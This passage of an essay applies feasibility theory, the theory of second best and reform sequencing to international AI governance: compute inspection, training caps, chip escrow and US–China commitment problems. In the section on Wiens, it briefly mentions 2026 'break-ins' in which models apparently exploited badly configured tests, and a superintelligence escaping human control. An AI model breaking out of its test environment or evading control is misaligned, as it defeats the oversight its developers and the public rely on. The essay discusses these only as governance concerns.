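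Hendrix draws a more modest conclusion than Simmons. The ideal may come first logically, since people need some idea of justice to recognise improvements, but they don't have to work it out before starting reform. They may do better to begin with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

### Hard limits and soft ones

People often call a proposal infeasible without saying what stands in its way. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, gives the example of a rule that every citizen must earn more than the national average. No government could carry it out, because it is mathematically impossible for everyone to be above average. By contrast, nobody knows whether worldwide nuclear disarmament could happen, and people can only make more or less educated guesses.

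Two years later, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* proposed a separate test for each kind of case, and Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017) quotes both. Under the first test, an outcome is infeasible if it would violate a *hard constraint*, such as logic or the laws of nature. Under the second, one outcome is more feasible than another if the people who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given *soft constraints* such as a country's economy, institutions and culture. Soft constraints make success less likely but can change.

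The ideal authority passes the first test, because no law of nature prevents governments from obeying an inspector. It does badly on the second. People who say that nobody could create the authority today are describing soft constraints, so their claim may not be true in twenty years.

Because the second test includes the words "who tried", a government can't make a proposal less feasible just by refusing to attempt it. Lawford-Smith added this condition so that people couldn't escape a duty by declining to perform it. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people sometimes have decent reasons for not trying. A government might want to cooperate but hold back because it has no assurance that others will, as seems to have happened when international economic cooperation collapsed between the world wars. A moral philosopher can reasonably set this problem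 aside when deciding what governments owe one another, but someone planning an AI treaty can't, because the fear that others will cheat is one of the main obstacles to agreement.

Wiens also notes that people usually use "feasible" more strictly than the first test does. In 2012 President Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria said it was not feasible to start a continental free trade area in Africa by 2017. He meant that conditions on the continent weren't ready, and he was right about the date, since the agreement came into force in 2019. Officials usually need this kind of judgement, because knowing whether inspectors could be at work by 2030 is more useful to them than knowing whether physics allows it.

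A low chance of success doesn't necessarily cancel a duty to try. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in one try. Your chance is one in 52, and you obviously ought to draw. But you lose nothing by drawing, and you have no better option. Gilabert's other example is closer to politics. Striking workers can demand a 20 per cent raise, which they probably won't get, or a 10 per cent raise, which they probably will. If they are very poor, they have good reason to ask for 10 per cent. Campaigners for an ideal authority are in a similar position if an ambitious demand would make them lose a smaller agreement.

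Gilabert also asks whether an ideal is accessible, meaning it can be reached from where we are, and whether it is stable, meaning it would last once reached. The distinction comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Accessibility and stability may depend on different things. An established authority could help keep itself stable by threatening to cut off the chip supply of any country that hides chips. The same threat can't help create the authority, because nobody is yet in a position to make it.

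The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used a similar division in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), where he asked whether an alternative was desirable, viable and achievable. A viable institution would keep doing what its designers intended if it were set up. An achievable one could be set up through a practical political strategy.

Wright wanted people to study whether an alternative would work even when it seemed out of reach, partly because their beliefs about what could work affect what they are willing to fight for. This is a good reason to draft a treaty that no government will sign. MIRI's draft can't create the political will for a training ban, but it lets a sceptical official examine how a ban would operate. If the official finds a fatal flaw, that is useful to know before anyone spends years campaigning for the ban.

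### Duties to make more possible

Soft constraints can change, so Gilabert argues that people sometimes have a duty to change them. A *dynamic duty* is a duty to change circumstances so that an outcome becomes possible, or at least more likely, whereas an ordinary duty is to bring the outcome about in present circumstances. For example, workers who once had no vote campaigned to get it, then used their votes to win laws on pay, working hours and safety. A campaign for those laws alone would have had less chance of success while legislators could ignore the workers.

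Gilabert uses a diagram to show how an ideal can change the choice of a next step. Society is at P and can move to either Q or S. S is better than Q, but the best outcome, R, can be reached only from Q. Someone who considers only the next step will choose S and lose the chance of R. A party leader might face this choice when deciding whether to join a coalition. Joining would win a few good policies now but leave a less progressive partner in charge of the agenda, while waiting for the next election might allow much deeper reforms.

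Research on verification is a plausible dynamic duty for governments that worry about AI. It could make a future restriction on dangerous projects enforceable, though it doesn't restrict any today. Hamlin similarly argues that although nobody can yet eradicate a disease that has no vaccine, the wish to eradicate it is a reason to fund the research. Hamlin adds that the research uses up resources, and that several things may each be feasible alone but not together. An expert who spends five years designing chip monitors can't spend the same years testing models for a national safety institute.

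Gilabert doesn't think a better future justifies every bad step towards it. An intermediate stage might violate basic rights, and some people would then suffer for the benefit of others. Society might also get stuck at that stage, or the stage might lead to a catastrophe instead of the better future. When nobody can estimate the odds and the stakes are extremely high, Gilabert suggests it may be right to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad.

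That advice is hard to follow with AI because both options risk catastrophe. An authority able to stop any project might become a tyranny, but without one, somebody might build a system that nobody can control. A reformer who follows the advice still has to decide which outcome is worse, and may reasonably want to know which is more likely.

### Inspection, a cap, or both

The first step towards a better arrangement might make things worse. Suppose, for example, that governments are considering international inspection of data centres and a cap on AI development. The table gives an invented value for each combination of these measures, with the present situation set at 0.

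| | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 0 | −3 |
| **Inspection** | −2 | +10 |

Inspection alone could make matters worse if each government learned how close its rival was and neither had to slow down. Inspectors might also take technical secrets home. A cap alone would restrain honest governments while a dishonest one secretly exceeded it. With both, inspectors could catch a violation early enough for other governments to respond.

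Suppose that governments can adopt only one measure at a time. If they accept only improvements, they will stay at 0 forever, because adopting either measure alone makes things worse. Perfect information about the first step and the best of intentions would not change this. Simmons and Gilabert are right that, to reach +10, somebody has to know that the two measures work well together and persuade governments to accept a temporary loss.

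The table also shows why reformers shouldn't assume that each step towards an ideal is an improvement. The best arrangement has both inspection and a cap. Adding only a cap to the present world, which has neither, would bring it closer to that arrangement but make it three points worse.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition for an efficient economy can't be met, meeting more of the others can make the economy less efficient. Perfect efficiency requires that, for any two goods, the rate at which consumers would exchange them equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If something permanently prevents this for one pair of goods, the best remaining arrangement will generally break the rule for other goods too.

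A polluting monopoly is a familiar example of how moving partway toward an ideal can do harm. In an ideal economy, firms would compete and would pay for their pollution. A monopolist produces less than competing firms would, to keep its price high. If the government can't make factories pay for their pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase both production and pollution, and leave people worse off.

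The theorem shows that a reform's resemblance to the ideal is not enough evidence that the reform is good. A government that expects never to get inspection should not adopt the cap just because it is "half of the solution". The arrows in the vector field approach can lead to the same mistake, since "more inspection" may be the wrong direction until a cap is achievable. But the theorem doesn't imply that partial reforms usually fail. If inspection alone were worth +1 in the table, governments could take it as a first step without any loss.

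### Comparing without an ideal

The economist Amartya Sen thinks that people don't need the ideal. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that we can judge one society more just than another without knowing what perfect justice would be, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without mentioning Everest. He also argues that knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank the alternatives. Gilabert quotes Sen's example of a person who prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. The mixture is closer in composition to red wine than white wine is, but this person likes it least.

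Gilabert replies that the similarities that matter depend on the principles behind the ideal. Someone who cares about taste has no reason to rank wines by how red they are. Likewise, a reformer who wants to stop anyone from secretly building a dangerous AI system can judge each arrangement by whether it would prevent this, rather than by how many parts of a treaty it contains.

This answers the wine example, but accepting it means accepting much of Sen's case. If the principle can rank the arrangements directly, picturing an ideal authority adds little to the ranking. In the table, anyone can see that +10 is better than 0, and 0 better than −2, without calling any of the four combinations ideal.

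But besides ranking arrangements, reformers have to decide whether it is worth going through one valued at −2 to reach one valued at +10. Sen's method can help with this if people compare whole routes as well as single steps, and if somebody has thought of combining inspection with a cap. Even if there were an arrangement worth +40 that nobody had imagined, the case for inspection and a cap would be the same. Reformers need a destination good enough to justify the loss along the way, which is much easier to find than an ideal.

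### Climbing without a map

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus compared the search for justice to mountain climbing. Each place is a possible society, and its height represents how just that society would be. Climbers who always go uphill will reach a summit, but it may be a low one, and they will have to go down to reach a higher one. That seems a good reason to find the highest mountain before setting out.

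Gaus thinks the usefulness of a distant ideal depends on the landscape. If there is only one smooth mountain, climbers can reach the top by going uphill, without knowing where it is. If the ground is so jagged that the height of one place is unrelated to the height of its neighbours, knowing where the summit is won't help them find a path. A distant target is useful between these extremes, where there are several peaks but neighbouring heights are still partly related.

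People can learn about small changes from experience, but a very different society exists only in theory, so they know much less about it. They often have to choose between a fairly reliable improvement close to the status quo and a much less certain one far from it. Gaus fears that people devoted to the ideal will give up the more reliable improvement too readily. He later cited research in which even talented forecasters, who could sometimes predict events five to ten years ahead, did little better than chance much beyond that.

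In the inspection example, governments could learn a good deal about the −2 by running trial inspections, but the +10 is a guess about a system that nobody has operated. Suppose that after adopting inspection, governments either add the cap or remain stuck at −2. If *p* is the chance that they add it, starting with inspection has a positive expected value when 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 0, so *p* must be more than one in six. If the full arrangement turns out to be worth only +3, *p* must be more than 40 per cent. Starting with the cap would require a chance of more than about 23 per cent even at the original +10. These calculations do not establish whether real reformers could meet the thresholds, but they do show that a mistake about the value of the full arrangement can do as much harm as a mistake about the next step.

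The ideal may also change. Karl Popper objected that it is futile to pursue an ultimate political aim that may change considerably on the way, because the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim. MIRI's team dropped its proposal for a centralised authority within about three months. Defenders of ideals usually say that the target is provisional and that they will revise it as they learn, which is sensible but doesn't recover what people have already sacrificed for the old target.

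Gilabert's better reply is to keep the principles and be flexible about the institutions. The failures of central planning, for example, show that one way of organising socialism didn't work, and a socialist might try another that serves the same values. Reformers who gave up on a central AI agency could likewise look for other ways to stop dangerous projects, as MIRI's team did.

But a principle alone isn't enough to choose the steps. MIRI's draft and Plan A both aim to prevent a catastrophe, yet they differ on whether data centres should publish their research. To judge whether publication is progress, a government needs some view of the institutions it is working towards, and Gaus's doubts are about that kind of knowledge.

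### Wiens's frontier

Wiens reaches a similar conclusion but starts from the economist's *production possibility frontier*, the boundary of what an economy can produce with its workers, materials and technology. An economy on the frontier can make more of one product by making less of another, but it needs more resources or better methods to go beyond the frontier.

Wiens extends the idea to politics, where the resources include money, technology, institutions and people's motivation. People can convert some resources into others. For instance, a government might use its schools to encourage a willingness to cooperate, though it then can't use the same lessons for something else. People can also invest resources, for example by reforming an institution now so that it can solve collective problems better later. A state of affairs is feasible only if people could bring it about with resources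 they have or could build up in these ways.

That stock can grow only so far, and Wiens thinks its limits are difficult, perhaps impossible, to discern. This makes it risky to use an ideal as a target. If the ideal is beyond the frontier, the best arrangement people can reach may look quite different from it, for the reasons Lipsey and Lancaster gave. Even if it is within the frontier, reformers may have no reliable way to know that. Wiens concludes that we can't reasonably expect pursuing ideals to lead to the best feasible outcome.

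Suppose that the United States and China have enough trust for either inspection or a cap, but not both. Then +10, which requires both, is beyond the frontier, and a government that starts with inspection will use up the available trust and finish at −2. But a year of honest reports about accidents might build enough trust for both measures. Wiens's model allows for this, because people can invest in a larger stock of trust. Gilabert would call making that investment a dynamic duty. They agree that the options can grow, but disagree about whether an ideal helps people decide which investments to make.

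Wiens proposes that philosophers study actual social failures instead. This works well in the example. If an earlier cap had collapsed because nobody could tell who was obeying it, an investigator would probably recommend inspection, and so arrive at the best combination without having imagined an ideal.

The method works only when people can survive a failure and study it. The break-ins of 2026 were such failures, and they revealed a good deal about how models behave when a test is badly configured. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody to investigate. For dangers like that, reformers have to imagine the failure and the institution that would prevent it, with all the uncertainty Gaus describes. The case for letting ideals guide reform is therefore stronger in AI governance than in most areas of politics, but only where waiting to learn from a failure would be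 too dangerous.

### Dangerous, discouraging or useless

Gillis defends ideals for AI against three objections. The first is that ideals are dangerous, and one version of it is that a plan for everybody leaves too little room for differences between people. Gillis quotes Robert Nozick, who asked whether any single kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and many others. Gillis replies that a plan for AI institutions need not say how people should live, and that some utopias are built around freedom. When Karnofsky asked people which of several imagined utopias they would most like to live in, one that stressed freedom did much better than the less liberal ones.

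The poll suggests that intolerant utopias are unpopular, but this is a weak safeguard because a government with enough power may not need its plans to be popular. An authority could also be dangerous even if it left everyone's private life alone. For example, Karnofsky's agency can call for military force against an AI project, and people might object to that even if the agency permits many ways of life.

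Another objection is that an attractive goal makes people careless about how they reach it. Popper thought that utopianism led to violence. Gillis answers that people can treat a utopia as a possible destination and change it when they think of something better. Imagining a utopia can also make people more rational because, like a thought experiment, it shows what a value would require in practice. Gillis admits that a particular ideal could still inspire irrational behaviour, and recommends open debate in which people can change their minds. Simmons's condition that every step be morally permissible would also help, provided that someone other than the ideal's supporters decides what is permissible.

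The second objection is that ideals demotivate people. A picture of excellent institutions may only remind people how bad the present ones are, and fear of extinction might move more people to act. Gillis thinks that different people respond to different things, and points to technology founders who were inspired by visions of the future. But those visions usually came with a product to build and money to make. The ideal authority offers neither, so it may be less motivating than the comparison suggests.

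The third objection is that ideals don't help anyone decide what to do. Gillis argues that ideals can set a broad direction while other researchers work out the details. In 2021, for example, the World Economic Forum described six possible futures for work, and which one people want affects which policies make sense today. If they want machines to take over only the dull tasks, developers should build AI that works alongside people, whereas a universal basic income becomes more important if they want machines to do all the work.

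This is a good example because the policies follow fairly directly from the goals. Getting from an ideal authority to next year's budget is harder, for the reasons Gaus and Wiens give. Gillis accepts that AI's path is uncertain and suggests choosing goals that people could reach by several routes. Gillis adds that planning may be worthwhile even if nobody follows the plan, because planning reveals what people find attractive about it.

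A reader who commented on the defence thought it had passed too quickly over another problem, that detailed ideals for advanced AI will almost inevitably look strange. A secular democracy whose citizens talk through glowing machines would baffle someone from a medieval kingdom, and advanced AI could change society at least as much again. A serious plan might have to discuss, for instance, whether digital workers should have legal rights. The reader feared that such work would embarrass a field already struggling for respectability. More modest plans, such as a better board structure for an AI company, would avoid this, but other researchers were already producing those.

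Gillis conceded that the original defence had not taken the ideal's strangeness seriously enough, but maintained that ideals for the nearer future needn't look so odd. The ideal looks somewhat less strange now that the Security Council discusses AI risks. But in his speech at the UN, Trump treated the idea of a world authority as a threat. Advocates now have to show governments that their ideal wouldn't be used against them, whereas before they had to show that it wasn't absurd.

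## In what order the steps should come

A government that wants both inspection of data centres and a cap on AI development can adopt one before the other, or both together. Economists argued over a similar choice after 1989, when the countries of Eastern Europe had to free prices, sell state firms and open their markets to trade. Those countries could introduce the reforms in parts over time (*gradualism*) or all at once (a *big bang*).

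Supporters of a big bang and gradualists both wanted reforms that nobody would reverse, as Roland explains in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*. Supporters of a big bang wanted to act during a policy window, while opposition was weak, and to move so fast that the next government could do little to reverse the reforms. Gradualists thought a smaller first reform would pass more easily, and they tried to order the reforms so that each one created supporters for the next.

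The better choice depends on who has to agree, what they know beforehand and how hard it is to turn back. Three formal models and some recent research on climate policy help answer these questions, though none of this work was done with AI in mind.

### A good reform that voters refuse

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would give 51 of them a gain of 5 each and cost the other 49 a loss of 1 each. The group would gain 206 in total. Everyone knows these figures, but only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The remaining 51 voters are two winners and 49 losers, and none of them can tell which they are. Each expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51, or about −0.76. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails by two votes.

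*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how this can happen with a cut in tariffs. In its model, workers in a protected industry must pay to retrain before they can find out how well they would do in an exporting one. The voters don't mind risk and correctly predict the total effects, so neither fear nor error explains the result. The result does depend on the assumption that a reform's chances are determined by how many people favour it, regardless of how strongly they feel. If the winners, who have more at stake, could cheaply gain more influence, for example by lobbying, the reform would pass.

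Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake, where voters adopt a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 30 voters would gain 5 and 70 would lose 1, but only ten of the winners know it. The other 90 each expect to gain (20 × 5 − 70) / 90, or about 0.33, so everybody votes yes. The 70 losers then find out that they have lost and vote for repeal. Voters who reject a reform don't learn who would have gained or lost, so they have no reason to change their minds at the next vote. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo.

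Their historical examples are Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. This fits the model, but these are the leading cases of successful liberalisation, and reforms that governments imposed and then abandoned would look different. There is also another explanation for why business changed its mind. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a later comment in the same journal, points out that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards. They will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they fully known how it would affect them. So a reform's later popularity is weak evidence that its opponents had misjudged their interests.

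The known winners could try to buy the votes they need. Promising 1 to each of the 51 doubtful voters would cost them 51 of their total gain of 245, and each doubtful voter would then expect +0.24. But once the reform had passed, the winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik mention this commitment problem, which is much more dangerous when the promise is about AI.

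A trial is often a better remedy. If the two hidden winners learned from it that they would gain, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. An AI company may oppose inspection because it can't tell whether the rules would burden it more than its competitors, and a trial at one data centre could give it a much better idea. If the trial instead revealed more losers than winners, nobody would have to adopt the reform and then repeal it.

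International agreements are different because each of the main parties usually has a veto. Suppose one government would gain 5 units from an agreement and the other would lose 1, but neither knows which it will be. Each expects to gain 2 on average, so both sign. If a study had identified the loser first, that government would have refused. Too much knowledge can therefore prevent an agreement between the United States and China that both would have accepted in ignorance. This supports Dafoe's advice to settle how to share the wealth from AI before anyone knows who will own it.

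The two governments should still find out whether inspectors can catch a cheat. Both need to know, and if inspectors can, an agreement becomes more attractive to each of them. But they should settle the division of gains and burdens early, before either knows which of them will lose by it. The loser may still want to leave once it finds out, so the agreement needs an exit rule strong enough to hold even then.

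### The price of turning back

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters know that the reform will work and are unsure only about who will gain. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, make the overall result uncertain too, as it was in Eastern Europe. They found that gradual reform may be easier to start and may encourage investment because firms have less reason to wait and see. It also lets a government stop early if the reform is failing.

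Some invented numbers show what this is worth. Suppose a reform has a 40 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 10. If it fails, the government has to undo it, at a cost of 5 if it introduced everything at once but only 1 if it stopped after a first stage. The expected values are:

- at once: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1;
- in stages: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, minus the cost of delay.

Staging is better if the loss from delay is less than 2.4. But the calculation assumes that the first stage reveals for certain whether the whole reform would work. If it reveals nothing, the government still has to guess, as it would have at the start, and has delayed the reform for no benefit.

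Most first stages would be somewhere in between. Suppose the first stage's result is right with probability *q*, whether the reform is good or bad, and the government always follows it. The government will sometimes abandon a reform that would have worked or complete one that fails. The value of staging is then 6.8*q* − 3.4, before subtracting any loss from delay. If the result is right 80 per cent of the time, staging is worth about 2, so the big bang is better if the loss from delay is more than about 1. If the result is right less than about 65 per cent of the time, staging is worse even with no loss from delay.

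A trial inspection might fail this test. Inspectors could find every chip in a data centre whose owner had volunteered for the trial, and governments would still know little about whether inspectors could find a secret data centre. A trial in which one team tries to hide chips from the inspectors would be more informative and no harder to abandon.

Supporters of a big bang worry that the policy window will close between the stages. In the example, suppose the first stage succeeds and reliably shows that it has, but there is a chance *w* that politics has changed by then and the government must undo it anyway. Staging is then worth 3.4 − 4.4*w*, which is more than the 1 from acting all at once unless *w* is above about 55 per cent. So a real risk of losing the window is not enough to justify acting all at once. It would be enough if the crisis that opened the window was likely to be forgotten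 within months, or if the first stage did harm while it lasted. If inspection without a cap did 2 units of harm during the trial, nearly all of staging's 2.4 advantage would be gone.

Reformers also have mixed feelings about making a reform easy to undo, because this lets them stop it if it fails but also lets opponents end it when it is succeeding. One answer is to let a trial's results determine whether it ends or continues by default. A trial could end automatically after two years unless inspectors had caught an agreed share of the staged violations. If they had, the inspections would continue until a legislature voted to end them.

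### Starting with the keenest states

Suppose five states want agreements of different depths: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale where 0 is no agreement. If all five write the agreement and adopt the middle member's preference, they will settle on 6. If only the three that want the deepest agreements begin, the middle preference is 8.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. They argue that founders can have a rational reason to start small. For example, founders who wait before admitting reluctant states can get a deeper agreement, but it will stay that deep only if those states later accept terms they would have voted against at the start.

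States outside the agreement will join only if they find membership better than staying out. Suppose each state dislikes an agreement in proportion to its distance from what the state wants, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 8 is the founders' terms. A state that prefers 4 finds the two equally bad, so a small benefit from membership would win it over. A state that prefers 2 is 2 away from no agreement but 6 away from the founders' terms, so it will join only if membership brings other benefits worth more than 4 or staying out carries an equivalent penalty. If it already enjoys the safety that the members' restraint provides, the founders will have to offer something that outsiders can't get.

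The newcomers also must not be able to rewrite the terms. With four members, a proposal to reduce the depth to 6 would get two votes and fail. The fifth member would supply a third vote, and a simple majority would then reduce it to 6, the depth it would have had if everybody had joined at once. A rule that four of the five must approve any change would let the two keenest states block this. But they need the third founder to accept that rule, and it wants 6, so it would rather have invited everyone on the first day. It may agree to start at 8 if there is no prospect of a wider agreement soon, and it will probably ask for something in return.

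The model fits AI badly in one respect. A few states can gain from trading freely with one another whatever the others do, but a few states that restrict AI gain little if the dangerous systems are being built elsewhere. The governments keenest to restrict AI are not the ones with the most computing power. If the United States prefers 2, middle powers could write an excellent agreement at 8 and have no dangerous systems of their own to inspect.

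The founders would depend on what they could offer or withhold. Access to ASML's machines, for example, might be valuable to a country that wanted to make advanced chips. Founders also have to use their small number to make deeper commitments, because that depth is supposed to justify a small membership. The signatories of the Paris Call are few but did not make deeper commitments.

### Early policies that make later ones easier

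Most economists think a price on carbon, through a tax or tradable permits, is the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but few governments began with one. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues asked whether earlier, less efficient policies could make a strict carbon price possible later, first in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and then in the finished article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).

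Research on climate policy describes four kinds of barrier: high costs, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will free ride by doing nothing. Each barrier limits how strict a policy can be, and the lowest limit at any time determines the strictest policy possible. Suppose costs would allow a strictness of 3, free riding 4, opposition 5 and institutions 6. Subsidies that make solar panels cheaper might raise the cost limit to 7, but policy could then rise only to 4, so the next step has to deal with free riding.

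An early policy can also raise one barrier while lowering another, or lock a country into a poor arrangement that its beneficiaries defend, a risk that Pahle and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard of proof is demanding, since a researcher has to show that a barrier existed, how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Their cases, California and Germany, are among the most advanced in climate policy, so they can show how a sequence may work but not how often one stalls.

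Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied a larger group, the G20 economies and eighteen other big emitters. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulations and research funding, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. Countries with a carbon price had adopted it after all or nearly all of the other types, on average between five and eighteen years later. They also had more policies than countries without a carbon price, and those with the most policies tended to set higher prices.

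This is good evidence of a common order, but weaker evidence that the early policies led to carbon pricing. Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a government already planning a carbon price might have introduced subsidies first to soften its effects. They also left out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark because the data for those countries were incomplete. These countries were among the first to price carbon, so they are the most likely to have done so without long preparation. More recent adopters seem to have needed fewer earlier policies, perhaps because clean technology had become cheaper or because they could copy their neighbours.

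Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed Swiss voters just before a 2021 referendum on climate law (*Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, 2023). People who thought earlier subsidies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, and the link was particularly strong among conservatives. People who lived near more charging stations for electric cars were also more willing to accept carbon prices on transport. The researchers randomly varied the carbon prices they described to voters, but could not randomly assign voters' opinions of past subsidies or where they lived. Some voters may have praised the old subsidies and supported the new price because they like climate policy in general.

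In *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, Clark reports a compatible result from a simulation of the American energy system. Subsidies spread clean technology quickly, but deep cuts in emissions also required penalties for polluters. Subsidies that stopped and started made later cuts more expensive. However, the modellers chose when the penalties would begin, so the simulation doesn't show whether the subsidies would have led a legislature to pass the penalties.

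A later test in the United States was discouraging. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered clean energy tax incentives worth up to an estimated $730 billion over ten years. In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* identified 32 House Republicans who might resist a full repeal, partly because their districts were receiving money. Fourteen Republicans still in Congress had written to the Speaker asking to keep the credits. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, all fourteen voted for the budget bill that would repeal the credits.

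The vote was on a large package, so the fourteen may still have cared about the credits. The law that President Trump signed in July 2025 scaled back some of the incentives, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, and the beneficiaries may have helped to save the rest. But a policy can send money to a politician's district without changing the politician's vote. Three years may also have been too short, since factories take time to build and their workers take time to become a lobby.

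### First steps for AI

A good first step in governing AI would teach governments something they need to know, build support for the next step, and be easy to abandon. It is hard to find a step that does all three.

| First step | What governments would learn | Who might support the next step | How easily they could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large chip clusters | How much computing power there is to control | Few people | Easily, though anyone who has seen the register keeps the information |
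| Trial inspections with hidden chips | Whether inspectors can catch a cheat | Trained inspectors and makers of monitoring devices | Easily, unless inspectors learn technical secrets |
| Compulsory audits of AI companies | What safety checks cost and what they miss | Auditors, and companies that already meet the standard | With some resistance from the auditors |
| Cap on training runs | How companies react to a limit | Makers of narrow AI tools, if the cap moves investment to them | Quickly, but a race might follow |
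| Publication of frontier research | Which training methods outsiders consider dangerous | Independent safety researchers | Not at all |

A chip register is useful for almost any later agreement, but it does not build a coalition. Audits create an industry with a reason to defend them. But auditors earn their fees from companies that keep developing AI, so they might support stricter audits and oppose a halt. An early step could then obstruct a later one, a bad lock-in that Pahle and colleagues would recognise as a danger. Reformers who want a halt therefore have more reason to be careful about creating a large audit industry than those who want a controlled takeoff.

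Trial inspections look like the best early step. Governments could learn a good deal from them, and the people who ran them would be able to explain to a sceptical minister what inspection can and can't do. But the main obstacle at present is the American government's refusal to consider global control. Better inspection won't change that by itself, just as cheaper solar panels couldn't stop another country from free riding. Still, if reformers waited for the politics to change before working on verification, the lack of verification would then hold them back.

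These steps do not have to come one at a time. A register and trial inspections can proceed together because neither makes the other worse, but a cap has to come after inspection or along with it.

### Giving up a lead

In a staged approach, the leading country must at some point give up an advantage before it can be certain that its rivals will keep their commitments. The rivals must trust a country that could still turn against them. Each side would therefore prefer the other to go first, and the United States and the Soviet Union had this dispute over nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

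Chips illustrate the difficulty. About 72 per cent of recent AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. If both countries moved their chips into monitored facilities at the same rate, then once each had moved nine-tenths of them, the United States would still have about 7 per cent of the world's total outside and China 1 per cent, and Chinese officials might reasonably object. To make the two unmonitored stocks equal from the beginning, the United States would have to move 86 per cent of its chips before China moved any. American officials would object because they would be exposing most of their chips before learning anything about China's.

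Countries could compromise by taking small steps in turn. Each country moves some chips and inspectors verify the move, so a country that is cheated loses only a little. This works as long as no single step is decisive. But after an intelligence explosion, the weaker country might have no later chance to punish a broken promise.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this last problem from the American side. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to destroy another country's independence even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but a rival that believed the United States could gain one might attack first. The promise is meant to make such an attack less likely, so it would serve American interests as well as the rival's.

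The promise is hard to believe for two reasons, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" and "type shift" problems. First, a penalty that matters to a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country enormously richer and stronger. Second, officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination is possible. A rival that correctly judged the present government's intentions would still know little about its successor's.

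In their model, the rival has to decide whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage, and it can't tell whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. The government can't prove its good intentions by spending a large sum now, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid an attack and have the chance to dominate later.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more useful, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. If an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose 30 from the damage to its reputation, it will make the promise, wait, and break it for a net gain of 70. American voters might not punish a leader for betraying a foreign rival, and other countries might no longer be able to.

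Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could give a third party something valuable to keep or destroy if the United States broke its promise. They think AI chips are a good candidate. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would never need to take them back, so there would be no date after which it could safely attack. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a government with a decisive advantage might seize them. The host would have to be able to destroy them as soon as it detected an attack.

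A stronger guarantee would make the betrayal impossible, for instance by training American AI systems to refuse any part in it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about had this property and that there were no secret ones. Each system would then have to pass the property on to any system it helped build. Developers who could do all this could also lock in bad principles.

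A rival doesn't need complete reassurance to hold back from attacking. Suppose that attacking would do it 10 units of harm and falling under American domination would do it 50. It then has reason to attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. It might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. The chance of domination is then 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American promises and safeguards reduced the last figure to 50 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 15 per cent, and the rival would not attack. The promises may not have to last forever, since the rival might expect to catch up.

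The order also matters because the first two figures may approach 100 per cent as AI improves. The same safeguards would then leave the rival facing a 50 per cent chance of domination. The United States would need much stronger safeguards, but its rivals would have less power to insist on them. Escrowed chips, inspections and limits on the use of AI weapons should therefore come before the lead is decisive, while a country would still lose a lot by breaking its promises.

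Acting early also makes the promises less alarming. Patell and Guest propose stricter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, but warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are close. Congress could pass those rules without revealing much while the weapons were still speculative. If it waited until a programme was near success, a rival might conclude from the same law that it had to attack soon.

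## The plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1949

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in stages while an international authority took control of atomic energy worldwide. The plan is the closest historical test of a staged route to a global authority over a dangerous technology, but it never got past negotiation. The Soviet Union rejected the American terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks that November.

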